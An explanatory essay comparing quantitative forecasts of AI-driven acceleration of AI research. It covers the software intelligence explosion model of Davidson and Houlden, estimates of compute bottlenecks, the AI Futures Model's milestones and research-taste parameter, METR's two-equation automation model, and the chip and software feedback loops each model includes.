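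"Software" here covers everything that improves AI apart from more computation, including better training data and techniques applied after the main training run. An improvement doubles software if it helps research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI would. Epoch AI estimates that training efficiency doubles every eight or nine months. Davidson and Houlden shorten this to six months to account for techniques applied after training, and then to three months because more efficient training also produces smarter AI, which they think is worth more than extra copies.

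In this model, half of recent AI progress comes from software and half from additional computation. With a fixed stock of chips, three years of AI progress therefore requires six years' worth of software progress, or 24 doublings. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so three years of progress is roughly three orders of magnitude.

The research equation is the usual one, with research input split in two:

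$$\frac{\dot S}{S} = a\left(L^{\alpha}C^{1-\alpha}\right)^{\lambda}S^{-\beta}, \qquad L = dS$$

$S$ is the level of software, $L$ is cognitive labour and $C$ is the compute available for experiments, which stays constant. Labour grows in proportion to software because AI does all the work. The exponent $\alpha$ sets how much labour matters compared with experiments, $\lambda$ describes crowding, $\beta$ describes how quickly improvements get harder to find, and $a$ and $d$ only set the scale. Each doubling of software takes

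$$2^{\,p\left(\frac{1}{r}-1\right)}, \qquad p=\lambda\alpha, \qquad r=\frac{\lambda\alpha}{\beta}$$

times as long as the one before. As in the simpler models, progress accelerates only if $r$ is above 1. Fixing the number of chips lowers $r$, because labour is then the only input that grows.

### The initial speed-up

How much faster would software improve with 900 times the labour and the same chips? Davidson and Houlden collected several estimates.

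| Method | Speed-up of software progress |
|---|---|
| Five AI researchers estimate the total effect | 10 times |
| The researchers estimate each source of speed-up separately | 28 times |
| Researchers estimate how much less compute would slow them down | 21 times |
| Breakdown for AI that matches the best programmers, from the forecast *AI 2027* | 5 times |
| The research equation above | 15 times |

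The last figure comes from setting $\alpha$ to 0.5 and $\lambda$ to 0.6. Having 30 times as many researchers then multiplies the pace by $30^{0.3}$, or 2.8. Having researchers who think 30 times as fast causes no crowding, so it multiplies the pace by $30^{0.5}$, or 5.5. This estimate depends on the model's most disputed assumption, that labour can make up for scarce experiments. The survey estimates have the advantage of coming from people who run such experiments, but none of these people has worked in a laboratory with 900 times the staff.

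Davidson and Houlden also mention a thought experiment that reverses the change. Suppose a leading AI company had a thirtieth as many researchers, each thinking at a thirtieth of normal speed. If its progress would then be far slower, having more and faster researchers might speed it up a lot. The two effects need not be equal, however, because a company can be short of researchers in the first case and short of chips in the second.

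The paper uses a range of 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8. This is below most of the estimates because weaker AI will have found some of the easy improvements before AI takes over research completely.

### The returns to software research

The best data on $r$ come from computer vision, where Epoch AI found that training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of research input. Davidson and Houlden make five adjustments to this figure.

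| Adjustment | Resulting r |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate from computer vision | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also makes AI smarter | 2.8 |
| Techniques applied after training add further gains | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer look for algorithms that work only on larger hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse before AI takes over research | 1.2 |

The estimate of 1.2 is the median of a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which gives about a 60 percent chance that $r$ starts above 1. Much of this is guesswork, and a single adjustment can reverse the conclusion. For example, the first adjustment doubles $r$, based on small machine-learning experiments that suggest multiplying by 1.7 and studies of human productivity that suggest 2.5. Leaving it out would lower the final estimate to 0.6, while leaving out the adjustment for larger hardware would raise it to 2.1.

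Davidson and Houlden also estimate $r$ while counting only reductions in the cost of running AI, and get 1 to 2. This estimate omits the three downward adjustments in the table, which together cut $r$ by about 70 percent. With them, it would be 0.3 to 0.6, so it does not confirm that $r$ would probably be above 1 without gains from smarter AI.

Newer evidence is somewhat more favourable to acceleration. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites central estimates by Ho and Whitfill between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research, all above the 0.83 that Epoch AI found for the chess engine Stockfish. It also warns that the data are limited and the assumptions simplified. Historical estimates like these cover periods when researchers had more chips each year. If the extra chips produced some of the progress, the returns to labour alone are lower than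 these estimates suggest.

### The limits of software

Davidson and Houlden put the ceiling on software 6 to 16 OOMs of training efficiency beyond the starting point. The median is 11.

Part of the distance is estimated by comparing AI training with human learning. A human lifetime of learning takes an estimated $10^{24}$ FLOP. If the first AI that automates AI research takes $10^{28}$ FLOP to train, human learning is 4 orders of magnitude more efficient. The model allows for a range of 2 to 6.

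The rest is room to improve on human learning. The brain has about $10^{14}$ synapses but, at one data point a second for 30 years, receives only about $10^9$ data points. According to *Chinchilla*, a study of language models, a model should train on about 20 pieces of text for each of its parameters, the adjustable numbers that roughly correspond to synapses. By that standard the brain has far too little data for its size, and a smaller brain with more data could learn as much with 4.5 OOMs less computation. Human experts also spend most of their lives learning things unrelated to their work, and skipping those could save another factor of 3 to 10 or more. Better data and learning algorithms could add further gains.

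A rule for language models may not apply to brains, and Davidson and Houlden call this distance a massive uncertainty. By default, *GATE* caps software progress from the start of 2025 at 4 OOMs, which is below Davidson and Houlden's range, and some of that progress would come before AI automates research.

The limit affects progress long before software reaches it. In the simulation, $r$ falls by the same amount with every doubling and is zero at the limit. Progress therefore stops accelerating once software has covered a fraction $1-1/r$ of the distance to the limit, where $r$ is the starting value. With the median values, that fraction is one sixth, so progress speeds up for less than 2 OOMs and then slows down. If $r$ starts at 3.6, progress speeds up for about 8 of the 11 OOMs.

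### Two examples by hand

If software now doubles every three months and automation makes progress eight times as fast, the first doubling takes 11.4 days. With $p = 0.3$ and $r = 2$, each later doubling takes 90 percent as long as the one before ($2^{-0.15}$). With $r = 0.6$, each takes 115 percent as long ($2^{0.2}$). The table leaves out the gradual fall in $r$.

| Doubling | Days if r = 2 | Days if r = 0.6 |
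|---|---|---|
| 1st | 11.4 | 11.4 |
| 2nd | 10.3 | 13.1 |
| 3rd | 9.3 | 15.1 |
| 10th | 4.5 | 40 |
| 20th | 1.6 | 159 |

At $r = 2$, the 24 doublings that make up three years of AI progress take three and a half months. At $r = 0.6$, they take more than five and a half years, which is slower than progress has been with growing numbers of chips. An $r$ below 1 rules out an explosion, but progress can still be fast for a while. At $r = 0.6$, the first year would contain about 12 or 13 doublings, three times the recent number.

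### How much progress fits into a year

Davidson and Houlden drew values at random from these ranges and ran the simulation many times. The table gives the probability that at least three or ten years' worth of AI progress, at recent rates, happens within one year or within four months.

| Version | 3 years in one year | 3 years in four months | 10 years in one year | 10 years in four months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
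| Main version | 56% | 41% | 17% | 12% |
| With time to train each new system | 57% | 41% | 19% | 14% |
| With AI's help building up over five years | 59% | 48% | 32% | 24% |

The paper rounds its main results for a single year to 60 and 20 percent and concludes that progress could easily be more than three times as fast over a year. Fitting thirty years of progress into one year would require software gains of about 30 orders of magnitude, or a new kind of AI that improves without large increases in effective compute.

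Whether progress accelerates has little effect on the one-year results. If the pace stayed constant after the initial speed-up, three years of progress in one year would require software to improve six times as fast as before, and ten years of progress would require 20 times. With initial speed-ups spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 2 to 32, the chances are 60 percent for three years and 17 percent for ten, almost the same as in the simulation, because runs that speed up and runs that slow down roughly cancel out. Acceleration matters much more over four months. At a constant pace, the chance of three years of progress in that time would be 21 percent instead of 41 percent, and ten years of progress would be impossible.

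Allowing time for training also makes little difference. In that version, each time software progress doubles in speed, developers must use one doubling of software to halve the length of a training run. This weakens the acceleration when $r$ is above 1. It also weakens the slowdown when $r$ is below 1, because developers can use longer training runs when progress is slower.

In the version with gradual help, the simulation starts when AI speeds up software research by only 10 percent. Software is further from its limits at that point, so Davidson and Houlden raise their median estimate of the distance to those limits to 14 OOMs and their median $r$ to 1.7. They think these more favourable inputs probably explain why ten years of progress in one year becomes almost twice as likely.

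In 2023, Davidson guessed that superintelligence would follow AGI in less than a year. The simulation supports this much less strongly than he stated it. He and Houlden roughly calculate that it would take about six years of progress from their starting point to reach an AI researcher far better than any person, and suppose that superintelligence in every cognitive field might take another four. The main version of the simulation gives a 17 percent chance of ten years of progress in one year. The ten-year estimate is partly based on a guess by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt about how much effective compute it takes to move up the ranks of a profession.

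The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the older claim. AI may be able to do all AI research before it can do all other cognitive work, in which case part of the ten years would pass before AGI in Davidson's sense. New chips would also keep arriving, and a year of chip growth at recent rates would add about half a year of progress, so somewhat more runs would reach ten years.

### Whether experiments hold back AI researchers

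Sceptics of a software intelligence explosion expect a shortage of chips for experiments to stop the acceleration. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, for instance, doubt that it would last beyond one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress, whereas Davidson and Houlden expect several.

The research equation above leaves no room for a hard limit of this kind. With $\alpha = 0.5$, ten times the labour always raises research input about threefold, however few chips there are. In the CES formula this corresponds to $\rho = 0$. If $\rho$ is below zero, a fixed stock of chips sets a ceiling. When labour and compute start with equal weight, unlimited labour raises research input by at most

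$$2^{-1/\rho}$$

Davidson discusses this objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which is labelled a rough research note. In the forum version, he calculates that $\rho = -0.2$ would limit the speed-up to about 30 times, even with an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers. This limit is very sensitive to $\rho$, rising to about 1,000 times at $\rho = -0.1$ and falling to four times at $\rho = -0.5$. Davidson quotes Epoch AI's admission that it knows of no good estimate of $\rho$.

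Progress could be very fast even with a ceiling of 30. At $\rho = -0.2$, 900 times the labour raises research input about tenfold, so Davidson and Houlden's median speed-up of 8 remains plausible. But research input could then rise only about threefold more before reaching the ceiling, and further improvements would keep getting harder to find. Progress could therefore speed up sharply at first and accelerate little after that.

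There is good reason to distrust the ceiling itself. If one researcher, thinking ten times more slowly than normal, had all of today's chips, the same formula with the same $\rho$ would imply that no number of geniuses could make progress more than 30 times as fast. Yet today's laboratories, with thousands of people thinking at normal speed, surely progress more than 30 times as fast as that researcher would. The ceiling of 30 depends on the assumption that labour and compute matter equally at present. But compute has grown far faster than labour, so if the two were strong complements, one of them should already have become a severe bottleneck.

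Davidson accepts this argument against the simple formula and thinks $\rho$ should be above −0.2 if one uses the formula at all. He finds the argument less convincing if the scarce input is the number of experiments close to the size of the largest training runs. Faster chips have not made these experiments more plentiful, because the training runs have grown too. Software still improved quickly in past years, so he and Houlden reduce $r$ only from 4 to 3 when compute stops growing.

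### Estimates from four AI companies

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well researchers can replace compute. They express this with $\sigma$, the elasticity of substitution that Jones and Tonetti use in place of $\rho$. If $\sigma$ is above 1, a software intelligence explosion requires only sufficient returns to research. Davidson and Houlden's equation has $\sigma$ equal to 1. If $\sigma$ is below 1, progress can explode only if each improvement makes the next one easier to find. If that were so, human researchers could have caused an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

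Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 27 company-years between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period. If a company can easily use compute instead of people, it should respond by buying far more compute per employee. Whitfill and Wu found this pattern, with an elasticity of 2.58, meaning that a doubling of wages relative to the price of compute went with a sixfold rise in compute per employee.

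They then replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it could run, which is research compute divided by training compute, and the result reversed. The price of one FLOP had fallen, but the price of one such experiment had risen faster than wages because training runs had grown so much. The companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on compute, as if they could not do without the experiments. This gives an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

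Better algorithms would not relieve that shortage. An algorithm that doubles the value of each FLOP does so for both the experiment and the full training run it imitates, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same.

| Data | σ with compute as the input | σ with near-frontier experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
| All companies and years | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
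| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe these checks as qualitatively similar. This is true of the right-hand column, but 0.89 is below 1. So even when compute is the input, the answer may depend on how one calculates its price.

The largest weakness is that Whitfill and Wu had no data on research compute. According to a press report, OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and they applied this ratio to every company in every year. The number of near-frontier experiments is therefore constant by assumption, and training compute appears on both sides of the second equation. The second elasticity then depends only on how the number of employees changed with prices, and the headcounts include sales and product staff. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate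 could be badly wrong.

Adding training compute to the equation changes the estimate, which they see as a sign against using plain compute. If plain compute were the right input, the estimate should stay the same. But it would probably change anyway when research compute is simply a third of training compute.

An elasticity of exactly zero is also hard to believe. It would mean that extra researchers are useless without more experiments. If the number of experiments had stayed constant, the companies would then have had no reason to hire more researchers, yet they hired thousands of people. Either the number of experiments grew or researchers can partly replace experiments. An elasticity between zero and 1 would fit that history and would still prevent an explosion with fixed chips, though it could allow a considerable speed-up first.

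### The case for experiments and the work of 2026

Better statistics from the same companies are unlikely to settle this, because wages, chip prices and training runs all changed together. In an Epoch AI article, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill argue that the data and assumptions behind the debate are shakier than most people realise and that experiments are now the best way to improve them. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to estimate the elasticity. A developer could give randomly chosen teams a tenth as many chips and measure how much less they improve an algorithm. It could also check how often an improvement found in a small experiment still works at full scale. If small experiments are reliable, a developer can run many more useful tests on a fixed stock of chips.

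Three papers from the autumn of 2026 extend the theory but do not supply the missing measurement. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) identifies four possible bottlenecks in the loop from better AI to better algorithms: human labour for tasks AI cannot do, compute for experiments, compute for running AI researchers and compute for training. A developer with a fixed number of chips would have to divide them among the three uses of compute, so running more AI researchers would leave fewer chips for testing their ideas.

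Davidson and Houlden simplify by putting smarter AI and more copies of AI on one scale. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates them. In its model, a 1 percent improvement in technology raises the research that each unit of compute can do by $\eta$ percent and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by $\mu$ percent. If $\mu$ is 0.5, doubling the level of technology reduces a human share of 10 percent to about 7 percent. Progress can then depend on how fast the last human tasks are automated as well as on how many copies run. But the model deliberately leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training, so it cannot show whether they would stop an explosion.

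*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* comes closest to a verdict on the dispute. It calls the evidence on compute mixed and concludes that the limited data weigh against a software-driven explosion if experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier training runs grow. Nobody has established whether experiments do need this, and the answer could change Davidson and Houlden's results considerably. If extra researchers were useless without extra experiments, even the initial speed-up would disappear. Someone who gave that extreme case a one-in-four chance would have to lower the probability of three years' progress in one year from 56 percent to 42 percent.

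## Two later models that start from AI research tasks

Davidson and Houlden's simulation begins when AI already does all AI research, so it doesn't estimate how long AI takes to reach that point. Two later models cover that earlier period. Both still measure progress in effective compute, but they track AI's share of AI research instead of its share of the whole economy.

The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project, covers AI progress from today's coding assistants to superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of its authors, each choose their own inputs and publish separate forecasts. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, which Thomas Kwa wrote in February 2026, reduces the same approach to two equations. Kwa counts 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model and 8 in his own.

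### Milestones in place of percentages

The AI Futures Model reports when AI passes five milestones. The last column gives the nearest point in Davidson's 2023 model.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Nearest point in the 2023 model |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | All the coding at a leading AI company | Partway from 20 to 100 percent of research tasks |
| Superhuman AI researcher | All AI research, with the judgement of the best human researcher | 100 percent of research tasks |
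| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research far beyond the best human | None |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | Virtually all cognitive tasks at least as well as top experts | AGI, or slightly beyond it |
| Superintelligence | Virtually all cognitive tasks far better than the best humans | Superintelligence |

A superintelligent AI researcher is "far beyond" the company's best researcher, which here means better by twice the gap between that researcher and the median one. A superintelligence exceeds the best human in nearly every field by twice the gap between that human and the median professional. Davidson's model and GATE stop at 100 percent of tasks, so these definitions add a way to measure ability past that point. But the AI Futures Project warns that its conversion from research skill to general ability is very rough, and the last two milestones depend on that conversion.

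### Dating the automated coder

Davidson based his training requirement on comparisons with the brain, while the AI Futures Model bases its requirement on METR's time horizons, the length of coding task that AI can complete. The model relates horizons to effective compute instead of dates, because extending the trend by date would ignore possible slowdowns in chips and hiring, as well as AI's help with its own development. It estimates the effective compute behind past systems, then extends the curve to find how much would produce the horizon an automated coder would need. The rest of the model calculates when developers will reach that level.

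The forecasts depend heavily on the shape of the curve. The group expects horizons to grow faster than exponentially, because an AI that outperformed people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which an exponential curve never reaches. In December 2025, replacing this assumption with ordinary exponential growth delayed Kokotajlo's forecast date for the automated coder by five years, to 2034. Kwa found that changing the parameter for this acceleration could move the date from 2028 to 2049.

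The required horizon is just as uncertain but matters less. By April 2026, Kokotajlo thought an automated coder would need an 80 percent success rate on tasks that take a person one year, while Lifland's figure was 125 years. The difference is seven doublings, which would take 31 months at Lifland's rate of one every four and a half months. In a reply on the AI Futures Project's blog, Lifland reported that switching between the two figures moves the date by only 14 months, from October 2028 to December 2029. The shift is smaller because doublings in the model are much faster by then.

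### From faster coding to faster research

The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of effective compute. By default the curve levels off at 105 percent, so it crosses 100 percent at a finite level of effective compute. The model combines human and AI labour across coding tasks using the same CES function as GATE, but with $\rho$ at −2, a stronger bottleneck than Davidson's −0.5. If AI did 90 percent of coding tasks in unlimited amounts and people moved to the remaining 10 percent, coding labour would rise 32-fold. Crowding would reduce this gain to roughly its square root, equivalent to the original staff working between five and six times as fast.

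Faster coding produces more experiments, but experiments also need chips. A second CES function, with $\rho$ near −0.15, combines coding labour with compute for experiments, so no amount of coding can fully make up for a shortage of chips.

These choices shifted the forecast by years. With median inputs, the group's earlier model for *AI 2027* put a somewhat stronger coding milestone in January 2027, and the new one put it almost five years later, in December 2031. About two of those years came from a smaller effect of automation before that milestone, partly because the old model had failed to account for software improvements getting harder to find. Another year came from counting experiment compute as an input, and the remaining two came from updated estimates and slower projected growth in compute and staff.

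### Research taste

The second stage, from the automated coder to the superhuman AI researcher, depends mainly on "research taste", the ability to set research directions, choose experiments and learn from their results. Lifland originally estimated that an experiment chosen by a top researcher is worth 3.7 times as much as one chosen by a median researcher. In the model, AI's taste improves as effective compute grows, and AI replaces the researchers whose taste it surpasses.

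Taste multiplies the value of every experiment, so it can keep speeding up research when more code no longer helps much. The research equation becomes

$$\dot S = T X S^{1-\beta}$$

where $S$ is software efficiency, $T$ is taste, $X$ is the output of experiments, and $\beta$ describes how quickly improvements get harder to find. Suppose that each doubling of effective compute raises taste by $m$ doublings. With a fixed stock of chips and no further gains in coding, taste alone can make progress accelerate if $m$ is larger than $\beta$. The ratio $m/\beta$ plays the part that returns to software research play in simpler models.

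In the median case, $m$ is 0.248 and $\beta$ is 0.315, so each doubling of software takes about 5 percent longer than the last. Taste doubles once every four software doublings, so each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes 20 percent longer than the one before. Taste alone makes progress accelerate in 38 percent of the simulations.

Small changes to the inputs can reverse that result. Lifland's median estimate for how steeply AI's taste improves was 2.1, while Kokotajlo's was 3.0. If $m$ rises in proportion, switching to Kokotajlo's figure alone raises it to about 0.35, past the threshold. Lifland calls this slope by far the most important input for takeoff.

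The same scale extends to superhuman researchers. If each equal step up in skill multiplies the value of an experiment by the same amount, a superintelligent AI researcher would choose experiments worth about 51 times ($3.7^3$) as much as a median researcher's. No one knows whether experiments that much better exist. The range of human skill gives some basis for the factor of 3.7, but the factor of 51 is an extrapolation far outside that range.

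### The revisions of 2026

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for top-expert-dominating AI moved earlier by about a year and a half. Both had shortened their estimates of the time horizon's doubling time, from five and a half months to four for Kokotajlo and four and a half for Lifland. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he required from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

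The August revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), relies less on time horizons. It adds two other ways to estimate when the automated coder will arrive, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. It gives uplift the most weight.

A simplified version of the uplift method needs three numbers. Kokotajlo puts uplift at 2 now and at 20 when the automated coder arrives, and he thinks the part above 1 doubles every five months. That part has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive around May 2028. If uplift were 1.2 today, the coder would arrive a year later. If the doubling time were ten months, it would arrive in early 2030.

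The doubling time therefore matters most, and the evidence for it is poor. One survey of Anthropic's employees put uplift at 1.25, and another about seven months later put it at 4. But the first figure is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of the company's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean, so some of the apparent growth may come from the change in method. Kokotajlo's estimate of a five-month doubling time is longer than the surveys suggest, partly because he defers to colleagues who think uplift is growing more slowly.

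The three methods give similar dates, which Kokotajlo takes as a reason for somewhat more confidence. I would be cautious about that agreement even if independent teams had produced the estimates, and I am more cautious here because the same people chose the inputs for all three.

The authors acknowledge that they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing. Lifland had seen the simplified model's result before he set his uplift inputs.

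The AI Futures Project also changed how it models the period after the automated coder in August. According to the project, earlier versions applied each software improvement immediately, whereas the new one simulates the training run needed to turn better algorithms into a better AI. This makes very fast takeoffs less likely. Lifland also raised his taste slope to 2.3 and the advantage of top researchers to 4, partly because of an unpublished evaluation of AI's research taste. By the same proportional reasoning, these two changes bring $m$ to about 0.29, still slightly below the 0.315 needed for acceleration.

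### How long the stages last

In December 2025, Lifland gave the clearest figures for the whole period from the automated coder to superintelligence. His simulations gave a 26 percent chance that it would last less than a year and a 43 percent chance that it would last less than three, so the median was above three years. His own estimates were 30 and 60 percent. He adjusted the simulation results mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

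Kokotajlo expects a faster transition. With his median inputs from April 2026, superintelligence arrives one year after the automated coder. Replacing only his taste slope with Lifland's lengthens the gap to 1.75 years.

A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog quoted dates from Kokotajlo's August forecast page for the stage from the automated coder to the superhuman AI researcher. These dates come from the version based on coding uplift.

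| Milestone | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | November 2026 | October 2027 | May 2031 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | April 2027 | November 2028 | September 2036 |

The medians are 13 months apart and the 90th percentiles more than five years apart. These differences are only a rough guide to the length of the stage, because the two dates in a column may come from different simulations. Kokotajlo's overall median for the superhuman AI researcher, December 2028, was also a month later than his median for top-expert-dominating AI. An AI that matches top experts at virtually everything should also match them at AI research, so a difference of a month or two between these dates means little.

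The closest equivalent to this stage in the 2023 model is the later part of the rise from 20 to 100 percent automation of research tasks. The full rise takes a median of 4.3 years. If coding is about half of AI research, the stage covers at most the second half of the tasks. By the simple arithmetic that reproduced Davidson's speed-up from automation, automating that half takes 39 percent of the 4.3 years, or 1.7 years. That is longer than Kokotajlo's 13 months but well within his range. The time from top-expert-dominating AI to superintelligence corresponds to the period that Davidson expects to last less than a year. The longer interval from automated coder to superintelligence doesn't match any single period in Davidson's model, because it starts before full automation and ends well after it.

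All the group's forecasts now assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible. If a government or company deliberately slowed development, every interval would be longer.

### METR's two equations

Kwa's model has no milestones and no separate measure of taste. It treats AI research as one set of tasks:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta} S^{1-\beta}$$

$$f = \frac{1}{1+e^{-v\,(\ln CS\,-\,\ln E)}}$$

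$L$ is the number of human researchers, $C$ is compute, and $f$ is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Effective compute is $CS$, and $E$ is the level of effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks. The first equation contains $L/(1-f)$ because people work only on the tasks AI cannot do. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\zeta$ set how much extra labour and compute add to research, and $v$ sets how quickly effective compute turns into automation.

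Kwa describes his inputs as educated guesses, drawn from other models and from asking around.

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Growth of software efficiency in January 2026 | 5-fold a year |
| Share of research tasks automated in January 2026 | 25 to 50 percent |
| 1/v | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| β | 0.3 to 1 |
| α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| Labour's part of that sum | 12 to 35 percent |
| Human researchers | Double every year until 2029, then grow 10 percent a year |
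| Compute | Grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then more slowly |

In the median simulation, AI does more than 99 percent of AI research tasks in 2032 (late 2032 in the summary, mid-2032 in the discussion). By 2035, research output is 300 to 3,000 times its starting level. The results depend most on $\beta$ and $v$. Kwa expects 99 percent automation after 2036 only if improvements get harder quickly and automation responds slowly to better AI.

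Automation contributes little to this growth. At the midpoints of Kwa's ranges, $\alpha$ is about 0.21. Automating 99 percent of tasks puts 100 times as many people on each remaining task, but this multiplies research output by only $100^{0.21}$, or about 2.6. Most of the rise in research output comes from compute, whose path Kwa sets in advance. Labour's share of the inputs has little effect on the date. Kwa attributes this to fast growth in both inputs, since automation multiplies labour while the supply of compute also rises.

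### One step along the curve

At $CS = E$, the automated share is 50 percent. If effective compute then grows by a factor of $e^{1/v}$, the exponent in the second equation becomes −1, and the share rises to $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 73 percent. In the middle of Kwa's range, $1/v$ is 2.85, so effective compute has to grow 17-fold. If it grows 5-fold a year, this takes $2.85/\ln 5 = 1.77$ years, or 21 months.

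Kwa describes the step as a gain in software, but his equation also includes compute. With compute growing 2.6-fold a year, the step takes 13 months and effective compute grows 13-fold, close to the 12-fold growth in the 2025 rerun of Davidson's model. The last column shows the same calculation for the whole range from 20 to 99 percent.

| 1/v | Growth needed from 50 to 73 percent | Time at 5-fold a year | Time at 13-fold a year | Time from 20 to 99 percent at 13-fold a year |
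|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4.5 times | 11 months | 7 months | 3.5 years |
| 2.85 | 17 times | 21 months | 13 months | 6.6 years |
| 4.2 | 67 times | 31 months | 20 months | 9.8 years |

These times are based on constant growth, but software progress in the simulation changes speed. At the midpoints, it slows by about a tenth in the first year because the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than research input.

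### What the conservative assumptions leave out

Kwa deliberately made three assumptions that delay automation. First, effective compute turns into automation at a steady rate, which leaves out the possibility that horizons grow faster than exponentially. Second, the share of tasks that AI automates approaches 100 percent but never reaches it. Third, extra work on one task cannot replace missing work on another, so automating half the tasks at most doubles what researchers get done.

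The model is conservative about the shape of automation, but not about every input. Labour and compute can replace each other more easily than in the AI Futures Model, and software efficiency starts out growing 5-fold a year, compared with roughly threefold in the 2025 rerun. At threefold growth, the step from 50 to 73 percent would take 17 months instead of 13.

Later surveys give some support to the starting share. If AI does 25 to 50 percent of tasks, researchers should get 1.33 to 2 times as much done. Participants in a May survey by METR (2026) reported that the value of their work had increased by a median factor of 1.4 to 2. In July, METR (2026) calculated a gain of about 2.8 times from an eightfold increase in code output, assuming researchers spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else. The May figure relies on participants' judgement of their own work, and the July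 figure counts all the extra code as equally useful.

Kwa says his model forecasts timelines, not takeoff, by which he means the period from a superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence. In the AI Futures Model, research taste that keeps improving beyond the human level drives progress during that period. Kwa's model has no variable for taste, and $f$ can only approach 100 percent. If superhuman taste made research many times more efficient, progress after 2032 would be much faster than his curves show. He still concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people slow it down. That is a strong claim to base on a model he built and wrote up in about 15 hours. He also doubts that anyone can test the model on earlier data, because AI did so little of the research before 2025.

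The curve takes 6.6 years to go from 20 to 99 percent automation, compared with 4.3 years for AI research to go from 20 to 100 percent in the 2023 model. At the midpoint, going from 20 to 99 percent takes 7.4 OOMs of effective compute, nearly twice Davidson's best-guess gap of 4 OOMs for the general economy, but effective compute also grows much faster than he assumed. The last 9 percentage points account for much of the 6.6 years, since going from 20 to 90 percent takes 4 years and going from 90 to 99 percent takes another 2.7. Kwa's model gives no corresponding figure for the general economy.

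## Which feedback loops each model includes

In Kwa's model and the AI Futures Model, AI can write better algorithms but cannot design better chips or build chip factories, and users set the supply of computing power in advance. In Davidson's 2023 model, AI also contributes to chip research. In *GATE*, AI can help with everything, but only by making the economy larger. Much of the disagreement about the years after full automation comes from these choices.

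AI can speed up its own progress through three feedback loops. It can find better algorithms, which produce better AI on existing chips. It can design chips that do more computation per dollar. And it can help build and run more chip factories. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes these loops, and calls progress driven by algorithms alone a software intelligence explosion and progress driven by all three a full-stack intelligence explosion.

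A feedback loop does not guarantee acceleration. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* points out that older technologies had feedback loops too. Better chips, for example, run better tools for designing chips.

### Delays and limits

The software loop should start first because it has the shortest delay. Some software improvements work on installed chips within days, and the rest arrive with the next training run, weeks or months later. A better chip design first has to be manufactured, which takes a year in the 2023 model, and it improves only the chips bought after that. Expanding chip production takes longest, because a chip factory takes two to five years to build and someone has to make the machines that go into it.

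*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* estimates that effective compute could rise by 20 to 30 OOMs before reaching physical limits. Figures from the other models suggest roughly how this total divides. Davidson and Houlden's median for software is 11 OOMs, and *GATE* allows 5 for chip efficiency. Energy limits the number of chips. *GATE* caps energy use at 1 percent of what the Earth radiates, or about 1.2 million gigawatts. If AI data centres used 100 gigawatts, they could grow about 12,000-fold before reaching that cap, which is another 4 OOMs.

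These add up to 20 OOMs if chips become more energy-efficient as fast as they become cheaper. Solar power in space could add around 9 more, since the Sun emits about two billion times as much energy as the Earth receives. All of these ceilings are uncertain. Using *GATE*'s own software figure of 4 OOMs would lower the total without space to 13.

### The loops in each model

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) and *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) both combine several feedback loops. The second treats research fields as a network where progress in one makes research in the others more productive.

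In the table, "AI labour" means AI does the research itself. "Investment" means AI helps only by increasing the output or revenue that pays for the input. "Outside" means the modeller sets the input's path in advance, and "absent" means the model holds the input fixed or does not represent it.

| Model | Better algorithms | Better chip designs | More chip production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bio Anchors | Outside | Outside | Outside |
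| Davidson, Full Takeoff Model | AI labour | AI labour | Investment |
| *GATE* | Investment | Investment | Investment |
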